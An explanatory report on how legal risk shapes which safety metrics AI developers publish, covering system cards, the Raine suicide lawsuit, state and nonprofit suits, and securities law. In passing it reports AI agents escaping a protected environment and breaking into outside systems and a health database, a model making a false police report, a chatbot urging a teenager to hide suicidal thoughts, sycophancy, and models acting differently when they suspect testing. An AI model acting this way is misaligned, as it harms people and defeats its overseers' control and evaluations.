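# How legal exposure shapes which safety metrics AI developers publish

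## What AI developers publish about safety and who can use it against them

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run safety evaluations on new models and publish some of the results. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, or whether it tends to behave harmfully, such as by going along with a user who wants to mislead voters. The results mostly appear in a system card (some developers call it a model card), a report that the developer releases with the model and that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

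Customers and researchers read these cards, but plaintiffs' lawyers, regulators and legislative staff can read them too, and a figure published to inform customers may later appear in a complaint or a bill. A developer that expects this has a motive to skip a test, choose a more favorable measure or word a finding vaguely. It is hard to establish how strong this motive is, since developers also leave results out for reasons unrelated to legal risk.

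### Inside a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a fair example. Anthropic released a successor model on 9 November, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users.

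The card runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas. One is catastrophic risk, which here means chemical and biological weapons and AI systems acting or doing research on their own. The others are cyberattack skills, the handling of harmful requests, safety when the model operates a computer, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and hired outside firms for some. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1, but did not get a complete one from that model alone.

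Anthropic has published plenty that a hostile reader could quote. It reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent predecessors did, and that it is less honest under pressure. The company also now rates the catastrophic risk from misaligned models as "low", where it had earlier said "very low". A company that feared every adverse use of such findings would probably not have published them, but they don't show what Anthropic left out.

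### One number and its parts

A metric is the exact quantity a developer reports, defined by what counts as a failure, which cases it covers, and what it is compared with. The September card's test of election-related requests is a small, clear example.

| Part | In the election test |
|---|---|
| Behaviour tested | Helping with election requests that break Anthropic's usage policy |
| Test cases | 300 harmful prompts, one message each, based on patterns in real use |
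| Set-up | The bare model, without standing instructions |
| Scoring rule | A response passes if it does not facilitate the harm requested |
| Numerator | 299 harmless responses (worked back from the percentage) |
| Denominator | 300 responses |
| Result | 99.67%, give or take 0.66 points |
| Comparison | Four earlier Claude models, each at 100% |

The figure of 299 is calculated from the percentage and the total of 300 prompts, both of which the card gives. This model therefore differs from the earlier ones by a single response, which is within the margin of error. The table supports Anthropic's statement that the model "declined nearly every violative prompt", but an opposing lawyer could also cite it to show that this was the only one of five models to help somebody interfere with an election.

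Even here, two rows of one table can be based on different numbers of answers. On a companion set of 300 harmless prompts, the earlier model Claude Opus 5 has a refusal rate of 0.17%. One refusal in 300 would be 0.33%, so the rate must be based on more than 300 answers. One refusal in 600 fits, probably because Anthropic pools runs with the model's step-by-step "thinking" switched on and off where users have the choice.

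The set-up can matter far more than that. In a test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another AI model playing the user, the new model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations (give or take 14 points) when it ran without added instructions, as a business customer might receive it through Anthropic's programming interface. The figure was 94% (give or take 7) on Anthropic's own chat site. The difference is the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. The card doesn't give the number of conversations, but if the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, each implies about fifty.

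Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Across all 16 policy areas and seven languages, the bare model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful single messages, against 96.34% for Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to name an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted such answers as failures, so a laxer rule would have produced a better score from the same transcripts. It describes its grading as deliberately conservative so that more kinds of failure come to light.

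Developers can also report a comparison without a rate. OpenAI writes in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the company's earlier model Sol. The ratio indicates the direction of change but not how often either model was flagged, since it would be the same for ten flags against twenty as for a thousand against two thousand.

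### Who decides what goes in

The developer of an AI model mostly decides what goes into its system card, the report published about the model. It picks the behaviours to test, writes or buys the test prompts, sets the scoring rule, chooses the earlier models for comparison and edits the text. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, lists system cards among the ways the company meets its voluntary commitments, such as those that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, is also voluntary. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers its legal obligations, including those under SB 53, California's transparency statute for advanced AI.

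The line between required and voluntary disclosure is not always clear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is part of a newer series, published every three to six months, that assesses the company's models and safeguards together, including models it runs only internally. Anthropic writes that the report may satisfy some regulatory requirements but that it did not design the report to satisfy all of them. Readers therefore cannot tell from a result's absence whether a rule required it.

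Developers can also revise a system card after publishing it. Anthropic issued a revised version of its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing it. The attached list of changes included corrections to a misdescribed chart, a wrong model name on several figures, and a wrong setting for one test. Such corrections are desirable, but they leave two versions in circulation that anyone can compare.

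Outside testing only somewhat reduces the developer's control over what is published. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when a developer lets outsiders see non-public information, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. They add that public information seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. They advocate independent auditing with deep access, which gives them a reason to stress these problems, but the September card supports their narrower point about test conditions. Despite the card's length, readers cannot tell from it how many self-harm conversations there were.

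### Three forms of adverse use

Adverse use means any later use of a published result against its publisher. Its three forms differ in who uses the result and how much that can cost the publisher.

Reanalysis is the easiest way to use published safety figures against a developer. Outsiders can recompute, combine or reinterpret the figures without a court's permission. In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its model refuses 99% of dangerous chemistry questions, and a graduate student uses the appendix to show that the rate falls to 80% when duplicate questions are removed.

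Two days after the 5.2 release, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, had gone through the new system card section by section, under blunt headings such as "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2" (that threat model concerns AI that automates research). A day later, cheema (2026) posted *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had reported that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal workings linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objected that confusing wording left the true prevalence unclear and that the card offered almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. cheema could make this complaint only because Anthropic had measured and published the figure, so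 a developer might decide to publish less. It might also decide to measure more, since that is what cheema asked for.

In litigation or enforcement, a private party or a public authority uses the result to support a legal claim. For example, the parents of an injured child might quote a developer's own published 7% failure rate on medical emergencies as proof that the company knew its chatbot was dangerous. The Raine lawsuit against OpenAI, over a teenager's suicide, belongs to this category. What such a number can prove varies by claim. Many claims depend on what the defendant knew or should have foreseen, and a dated document with the defendant's name on it is convenient evidence of both.

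The third form, the precedent effect, is slower and easier to overlook. It occurs when a published metric or threshold becomes the standard to which its publisher, or the whole industry, is later held. ("Precedent" is used here more broadly than in law, where it means a court ruling that guides later courts.) For example, one company might report blocking 98% of requests for malware, and three years later a legislature might make 98% the legal minimum, even if no one had sued or criticised the company. A developer that expects this may be as hesitant to publish an excellent result as a poor one, because its next model may not do as well.

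### Why an unpublished result is not a safe one

In the United States, a company that keeps bad test results private may still have to hand them over in a lawsuit. In discovery, the pretrial stage of a civil lawsuit, each side can compel the other to produce evidence. The federal rules let a party demand any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless a privilege protects it. In a suit over a chatbot's behaviour, that could include test transcripts, early drafts of the system card, spreadsheets of scores left out of the published card, and messages in which employees argued about whether to include those scores. Lawyers can also question those employees under oath.

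The exceptions to disclosure are narrower than people often suppose. Privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and a related doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company can't keep a failure rate secret by copying a lawyer into an email about it. A judge may order the other side to keep documents confidential, but the other side's lawyers still read them. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant records, and a court can penalise it for destroying them. Regulators can also use subpoenas to obtain records. Most civil-law countries give private litigants much less access to the other side's documents.

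Withholding a result therefore changes the odds and timing of legal exposure, and it can make the exposure worse. If a company publishes a 7% failure rate, a plaintiff can argue that it knew about the failures, and if the figure instead comes out of an internal file, the plaintiff can also argue that the company kept quiet. But discovery happens only if somebody sues and the suit survives early motions to dismiss, and many cases settle before the documents become public. An executive may judge, perhaps correctly, that a given result will never surface, but the company can be certain of that only if it never runs the test.

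### Other reasons for leaving a result out

Developers leave out some details to protect the public. Anthropic describes in general terms how Trajectory Labs' testers broke hacking tasks into innocent-looking requests and then used a weaker model to assemble the pieces. Publishing the complete transcripts would come close to giving attackers a manual. The February risk report's table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted, next to an appendix on protecting the model's files from theft, and security is the most likely reason for that omission too.

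Trade secrets account for other omissions. The September card describes the training data as a proprietary mix and gives only general categories of sources. Brundage and colleagues, who object to companies assessing their own work, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

Money and time also affect which safety metrics developers publish. An uplift trial, which compares how people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, requires participants, supervision and weeks of work. Anthropic reserves the option to skip these trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

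Marketing also influences what developers publish, separately from legal exposure, because launch announcements are meant to sell the product. Anthropic's November announcement leads with software migrations, open problems in black-hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and covers safety much further down the page. A developer may leave out a dull or mildly embarrassing safety result simply because it doesn't want to spend space on it in a launch.

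Finally, the test may be bad. Anthropic plans to drop an evaluation of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" label required all ten, so the company is not hiding a damaging result. But a later model might score much higher, and dropping the test would then spare Anthropic from publishing an awkward result, even if the result meant little. In the same card, Anthropic still published a result on running covert influence campaigns despite the test's weakness. The result fell within the range of one of the company's own harm thresholds, but Anthropic called it inconclusive because the targets were simulated people.

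Developers seldom explain why they left something out of a safety publication, and when they do, they have an interest in the explanation. Companies do foresee that speaking about safety can hurt them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic had warned prospective investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". However, that warning was about the company's stance on policy and is not evidence that anyone cut anything from a system card.

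Security, trade secrets, cost, marketing and weak measurement also affect what developers publish. To estimate how much fear of adverse use adds, one would want cases in which the legal risk changed while these other reasons stayed the same, or internal records of why a company decided as it did.

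## How published results have been used against AI developers

Since August 2025, plaintiffs and public authorities in the United States have built several cases partly on what AI developers published about themselves. In the clearest use of a test score, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide used two figures from an OpenAI system card in their lawsuit. Most of the other cases rely on incident reports, reassuring claims about safety, or executives' opinions about where AI is heading. The role of published material in an export-control action against Anthropic is unknown.

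| Who acted, and when | Against whom | Published material involved |
|---|---|---|
| Raine family, August 2025 | OpenAI | Self-harm test scores |
| Florida, June 2026; eight other states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Safety claims; the eight also cite incident admissions |
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Chatbot subscribers, September 2026 | Four developers | Leaders' support for slowing AI development |
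| Federal Trade Commission, confirmed October 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unclear; the agency reportedly sought records of safety incidents |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Five developers | Executives' opinions, a securities filing, incidents |

A developer worried that its test scores will be used against it in court can publish fewer of them, but that would not protect it from a suit based on its chief executive's interviews. Any effect these cases have on system cards therefore depends partly on whether they rely on test results or on other public statements.

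### The self-harm scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died in April after months of conversations with GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

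OpenAI published the system card for a newer model, GPT-5, nineteen days before the Raines sued. The Raines took from it two scores for the older GPT-4o, both in the category "self-harm/instructions". GPT-4o scored 100% on tests consisting of a single harmful question, and 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation, in which a model that refuses a blunt request may still comply later. The Raines argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but tested it almost entirely with single questions, and so "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

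The comparison has a weakness because more changed than the number of rounds. The 73.5% almost certainly comes from a set of tests that OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks, which uses the same category label. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two months after the suit, describes these tests as deliberately difficult. The company built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 explains that the company switched tests because models were scoring so high on the older, standard ones that it could no longer use them to measure progress.

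The prompts therefore differed as well. If a teacher follows an easy quiz with a longer exam made up of questions that earlier classes got wrong, marks will fall, but nobody can tell from them how much of the fall is due to length. Nobody can tell this from GPT-4o's 26.5-point drop either. The lower score also doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled about a quarter of real conversations about self-harm.

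The Raines also call the figures success rates for "identifying" self-harm, but OpenAI's metric for the Production Benchmarks, "not_unsafe", records whether a reply avoided content that the company's policy forbids. A model could miss every sign that a user is suicidal and still pass if it said nothing forbidden. If anything, this difference helps the Raines, because it makes a high score less reassuring.

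The plaintiffs' narrower argument is stronger. A perfect score on single questions gave the public little evidence of how GPT-4o would behave over months of conversation with one person. OpenAI conceded something close to this on the day the suit was filed, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones.

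The scores bear on several of the complaint's seven legal claims, including failure to warn. The Raines say California law requires a manufacturer to warn consumers of dangers it knew of, or could have known of given the science of the time. The 73.5% score supports "could have known", because OpenAI could presumably have run longer tests before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI did know, because the company published the figure almost fifteen months after that release and the Raines give no date for the test. Their allegation that OpenAI "actively concealed" the danger would be much stronger with internal records from 2024, which discovery might supply.

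The Raines also use a good score against OpenAI. They say the company's Moderation API, an automated filter for harmful text, detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. They allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safety feature then ended the conversations or notified his parents. The high accuracy supports their argument that OpenAI had the means to make a safer product and didn't use them. A developer that published only its best results would still be open to this argument.

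OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied responsibility. It blamed Adam's misuse of the product for any harm and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those arguments concern the cause of his death and do not address whether the company had tested the model properly.

The Raines want damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide methods and OpenAI to undergo quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If they won on the ground that a careful developer would have tested long conversations, other developers would have good reason to treat such tests as the minimum. This precedent effect would start from a column in a table that OpenAI had included to compare its new model with the old one.

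### The later ChatGPT cases and the 0.15% estimate

Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits in California in early November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Because this allegation rests on internal warnings, it does not depend on anything in a system card.

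California has since put many of these cases before one court. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a San Francisco judge had granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits and had paused them until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the court coordinated the cases because they share questions of law and fact. By 1 December, 33 suits had been coordinated, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

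When one court coordinates the pretrial work across lawsuits, a single order to hand over GPT-4o's test records may serve dozens of plaintiffs who would otherwise each have to seek one separately.

In October 2025, OpenAI published another number that potential plaintiffs could use. In a blog post that accompanied its addendum, it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

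This estimate covers how many users were in distress but not how often ChatGPT answered them badly, so it could not prove a defect the way a failure rate might. Plaintiffs would most likely use it to show foreseeability, since a company that estimates it has over a million such users a week can hardly argue that it did not expect vulnerable people to rely on its product. OpenAI could reply that any group of 800 million people will include many in distress, and that it published the estimate as part of an effort to help them.

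The Raines filed their complaint two months before the figure was published, and it is unclear whether any later complaint quotes it. The November suits came soon after publication, but Fortune's account of them concentrates on the internal warnings. The estimate shows how easily a percentage can be turned into a more alarming headcount, but it should not count as an example of a result being used against a developer in court unless a complaint is found that quotes it.

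### State suits over promises of safety

State governments have mostly challenged OpenAI's reassurances. Florida sued in June 2026 under its statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges in its complaint that the company's misrepresentations about ChatGPT and its careless release of the product caused harms that include suicides and help given to mass shooters. The department also asks the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, according to a summary by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

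Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. As evidence that these claims were a façade, they cite the app's age rating of 12+ or 13+ and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say OpenAI did not keep. They also cite whistleblowers and allege that users can easily get around some of the safeguards.

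A deception claim depends on a gap between what a company told people and what was true. Reassuring statements therefore put a developer at risk, while a published failure rate may help its defence, because the company can argue that it disclosed the problem. How much this would help is uncertain, since few parents read system cards and a judge might give little weight to a frank table that customers never saw. The same failure rate would probably hurt the developer in the Raines' claims about the product's design. Because the two kinds of suit give developers different reasons to publish or withhold a result, legal risk in general doesn't predict whether a given result will appear.

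As part of the states' case, Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If such a claim succeeded, developers would have a reason to contain their experiments better, and might also have a reason to run fewer of them.

### OpenAI's own incident reports

The eight states also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has published a series of reports on its agents' misbehaviour. Fortune had counted 19 cases by mid-October (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

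Unlike an evaluation, an incident report describes something that happened outside a test. The developer still decides how to describe the event and sometimes when to disclose it, but it cannot design the circumstances as it would design test cases. Incident reports appeal to plaintiffs because an intrusion into someone else's computers leaves much less room than a failure rate in a simulation to argue about whether the failure would ever occur in practice.

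Advocacy groups have also used the reports politically. J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on AI governance, cited the Hugging Face incident in the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* to argue against a new voluntary safety alliance of technology companies. Public Citizen was later one of the four nonprofits that sued in November. The first paragraph of their complaint, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, describes hundreds of agents that escaped OpenAI's protected environment in July and broke into an outside platform. It then describes other incidents, including an agent's intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police.

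For these incidents, the nonprofits mostly cite newspapers and broadcasters. Once a developer discloses an incident, journalists add victims' accounts and officials' reactions, so the version in a complaint may be harsher than the company's own. Delay can make it harsher still. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government learned only in September of an intrusion in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The nonprofits similarly stress that OpenAI took days to discover the July escape.

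A company that reads these complaints might equally decide to disclose less or to disclose sooner, since part of the criticism is about late disclosure. The complaints do not show which lesson OpenAI drew.

### Executives' warnings and a securities filing

The November suit is much more ambitious than the Raines'. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes it as a bid to block five companies' development of AI models. The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit on 12 November under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence, roughly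 AI that matches people at most mental work. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Much of the complaint's introduction consists of the defendants' own warnings. The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) also described the suit as being about concerns that the companies' own leaders had voiced.

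None of these statements reports a measurement. Amodei's 25% is a personal forecast that isn't based on test cases, so nobody can reanalyse it as they might a failure rate. The nonprofits use such statements to argue that the defendants know their products are dangerous. An executive's sincere statement is reasonable evidence of what the executive believed, but it is weaker evidence of how large the danger is, and it cannot settle whether building the technology breaks California law.

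The suit also shows how quickly plaintiffs can use a disclosure. On 10 November, Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, filed an amended registration statement, the document that tells investors about a company and its risks. The nonprofits cited it two days later. According to their complaint, Anthropic had warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

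Anthropic had a legal reason to be blunt, since securities law makes companies liable for false or misleading registration statements. But a warning that protects the company against shareholder claims may also give other plaintiffs evidence to use against it. Anthropic had to weigh these two risks, and in this case it disclosed.

Two other warnings in the prospectus concern safety more directly. One, reported by Stanciuc, is about political backlash against Anthropic's safety positions. The other tells investors that the company's ability to measure alignment is declining. This is close to the subject matter of a system card, and it could be more useful to a hostile lawyer than a remark about insurance. If a developer doubts its own measurements, its good alignment scores become less persuasive, including any it might want to cite in its defence. Anthropic had already published evidence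 of the problem in its November system card, which reported that the model's suspicion of being tested affected some of its choices. Cutting the card would not have hidden the problem from investors or other readers of the prospectus.

Executives' calls for caution have also led to a lawsuit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

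Antitrust law forbids certain agreements, but several people can publicly hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and their suit was less than three months old in early December. Within eight weeks, one group of plaintiffs had treated support for a slowdown as collusion, and another had quoted the industry's warnings as grounds for a compulsory halt. An executive who wanted to avoid both claims would have to say very little about risk, whatever the system card contained.

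### Federal investigators and the June export controls

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can demand documents without quoting anything a company has published. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

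A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not establish that anyone broke the law. Given what the agency asked for, public incident reports may have prompted its interest, but it could have had broader reasons for opening the investigation.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare gives this account in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

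It has not been established that the government was punishing Anthropic for publishing alarming test results. Officials could have relied on their own tests or on information that Anthropic gave them privately. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release, so officials clearly wanted sources of information other than system cards. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) suggests that the government's reasoning will be hard to trace from outside. Until more comes out, the episode is not evidence that candid evaluations bring penalties.

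### What OpenAI published after the Raines sued

After the Raine complaint, OpenAI published more detail on some of the most sensitive subjects, which suggests that the complaint did not deter it from publishing such results. Its October 2025 addendum introduced two sets of tests, one on unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one on users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI compared the 15 August version of its default model with an update it launched on 3 October.

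Between the August and October models, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% in the emotional reliance cases and from 27.3% to 92.6% in the mental health cases. On "self-harm/instructions", the category the Raines had quoted, the score rose from 80.5% to 89%. OpenAI also published some results that got slightly worse. The score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the rate of invented answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

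OpenAI did not have to publish the 27.3%. It ran the new tests on the August model only after launch, since they did not exist before then. Someone whose relative came to harm while using ChatGPT in September 2025 could now quote that figure much as the Raines quoted the 73.5%, and OpenAI could again reply that the test cases were deliberately difficult.

The addendum can also be read more sceptically. OpenAI published the low scores only once it had an improved model to compare them with, and presented them as the baseline for that improvement. If a company reports problems only after fixing them, every document looks candid, but its customers go weeks without a warning. One addendum cannot show whether OpenAI does this as a rule. OpenAI may also have published the results for the sake of the more than 170 mental health experts who worked with it on the update, or because of public pressure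 after Adam's death.

The later cards make it harder to argue that OpenAI has retreated on this subject. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and it reports these tests in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They are close to the kind of test the Raines accused it of neglecting. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports a score of 87.8% in its standard self-harm category, lower than GPT-5.2 Instant's 93.6%.

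OpenAI says repeatedly that these error rates do not represent average use, and notes that it tests the GPT-5.5 model without the extra safeguards around the finished product. These qualifications help readers interpret the scores, and would also help a defence lawyer. It is unclear from the wording whether OpenAI wrote them with litigation in mind.

OpenAI's record also cannot show which tests it ran but did not publish, or what other developers decided after reading the Raine complaint. The easiest precaution would be to stop printing older models' scores next to new ones, since the Raines took their figures from such a comparison. OpenAI still prints these comparisons for self-harm, in a table that sets GPT-5.5 Instant beside three of its predecessors.

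## What the law penalises: false numbers, half-truths and silence

A developer with a bad test result can publish the exact figure, publish only the flattering part, give a general assurance or say nothing. In the United States, the legal risk depends on which of these it chooses and who is suing. Investors usually need to show that the developer made a false or misleading statement. People injured by a product may have a claim even if its maker said nothing, because the maker can have a duty to warn them. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish some safety results, so saying nothing can break the law.

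### Saying nothing to investors

The main US rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote under a 1934 statute. Paragraph (b) bars a company from misstating a material fact, or from omitting one if the omission makes its other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the information available. Investors who sue must also show a loss and "scienter", meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness.

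In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that paragraph (b) does not cover pure silence. Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken an SEC regulation on disclosing known trends and that this was enough for a fraud claim.

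Justice Sonia Sotomayor rejected the argument for two reasons. First, Rule 10b-5(b) concerns facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading, so a court must first find a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. Second, when Congress wanted to penalise silence itself, it did so expressly, in Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. She compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

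Suppose a listed AI developer finds that its model complies with 20% of requests for malware. Investors probably have no claim under paragraph (b) if the company never discusses malware, but they may well have one if it announces that the model refused every request in an easier test and leaves out the 20% result. Discussing a subject therefore exposes the company to some legal risk, and a 200-page system card covers many subjects.

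Under the ruling, the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure regulations, and investors can still sue if omitting a trend makes another statement misleading. The Court declined to say when a statement becomes a half-truth, which is what a developer's lawyers would most need to know when editing a system card.

Silence is riskier in a registration statement. Under Section 11, people who buy the shares it covers can sue over an untrue statement, a half-truth or the omission of a required fact, and need not prove intent to deceive. If a company reported a 20% failure rate as 2% because of an honest spreadsheet error, it would have a good defence under Rule 10b-5 but could still be liable under Section 11.

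This stricter liability applies to the registration statement Anthropic filed for its public offering. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* describes more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the filing, including "existential risks to humanity". Section 11 does not ordinarily cover system cards, which are separate documents. But a failure rate in a card could help investors prove that a reassuring sentence in the registration statement was false.

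### Opinions and vague assurances

Developers often word safety findings as judgments, as Anthropic does when it rates the catastrophic risk from misaligned models as "low". The leading case on such statements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued it under Section 11.

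Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. If a competitor overtook a company's televisions last month, a chief executive who says they have the highest resolution on the market has stated a falsehood, but if she says she believes they do, her statement is true as long as she does believe it.

An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact, such as a reference to a patented technology that the company doesn't use. A company can also mislead investors by leaving out facts about how it formed the opinion, which may be harder to avoid. For example, "We believe our conduct is lawful" suggests that somebody consulted a lawyer, so it could mislead if nobody did, or if the lawyers advised the opposite. The company needn't report every doubt. If six senior lawyers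 approved a practice and one junior colleague was unsure, it could leave out the junior's view.

By the same reasoning, a registration statement that called the risk of a model helping to build a biological weapon "low" would imply that the company had done some relevant testing. Investors could sue if it had done none, or if its own specialists had concluded that the risk was high. The investors would have to identify the specific facts the company left out, which Kagan called "no small task". Investors also consider hedges, surrounding text and industry custom, and they expect a more detailed opinion to rest on a more detailed investigation. The case concerned Section 11, but several federal appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

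Omnicare argued that this kind of liability would make companies stop offering opinions. Kagan saw no sign of that, since sellers have strong commercial reasons to talk about what they sell. She added that a company can protect itself by explaining the basis for an opinion or admitting how tentative it is. For a developer, that would mean publishing more about its tests.

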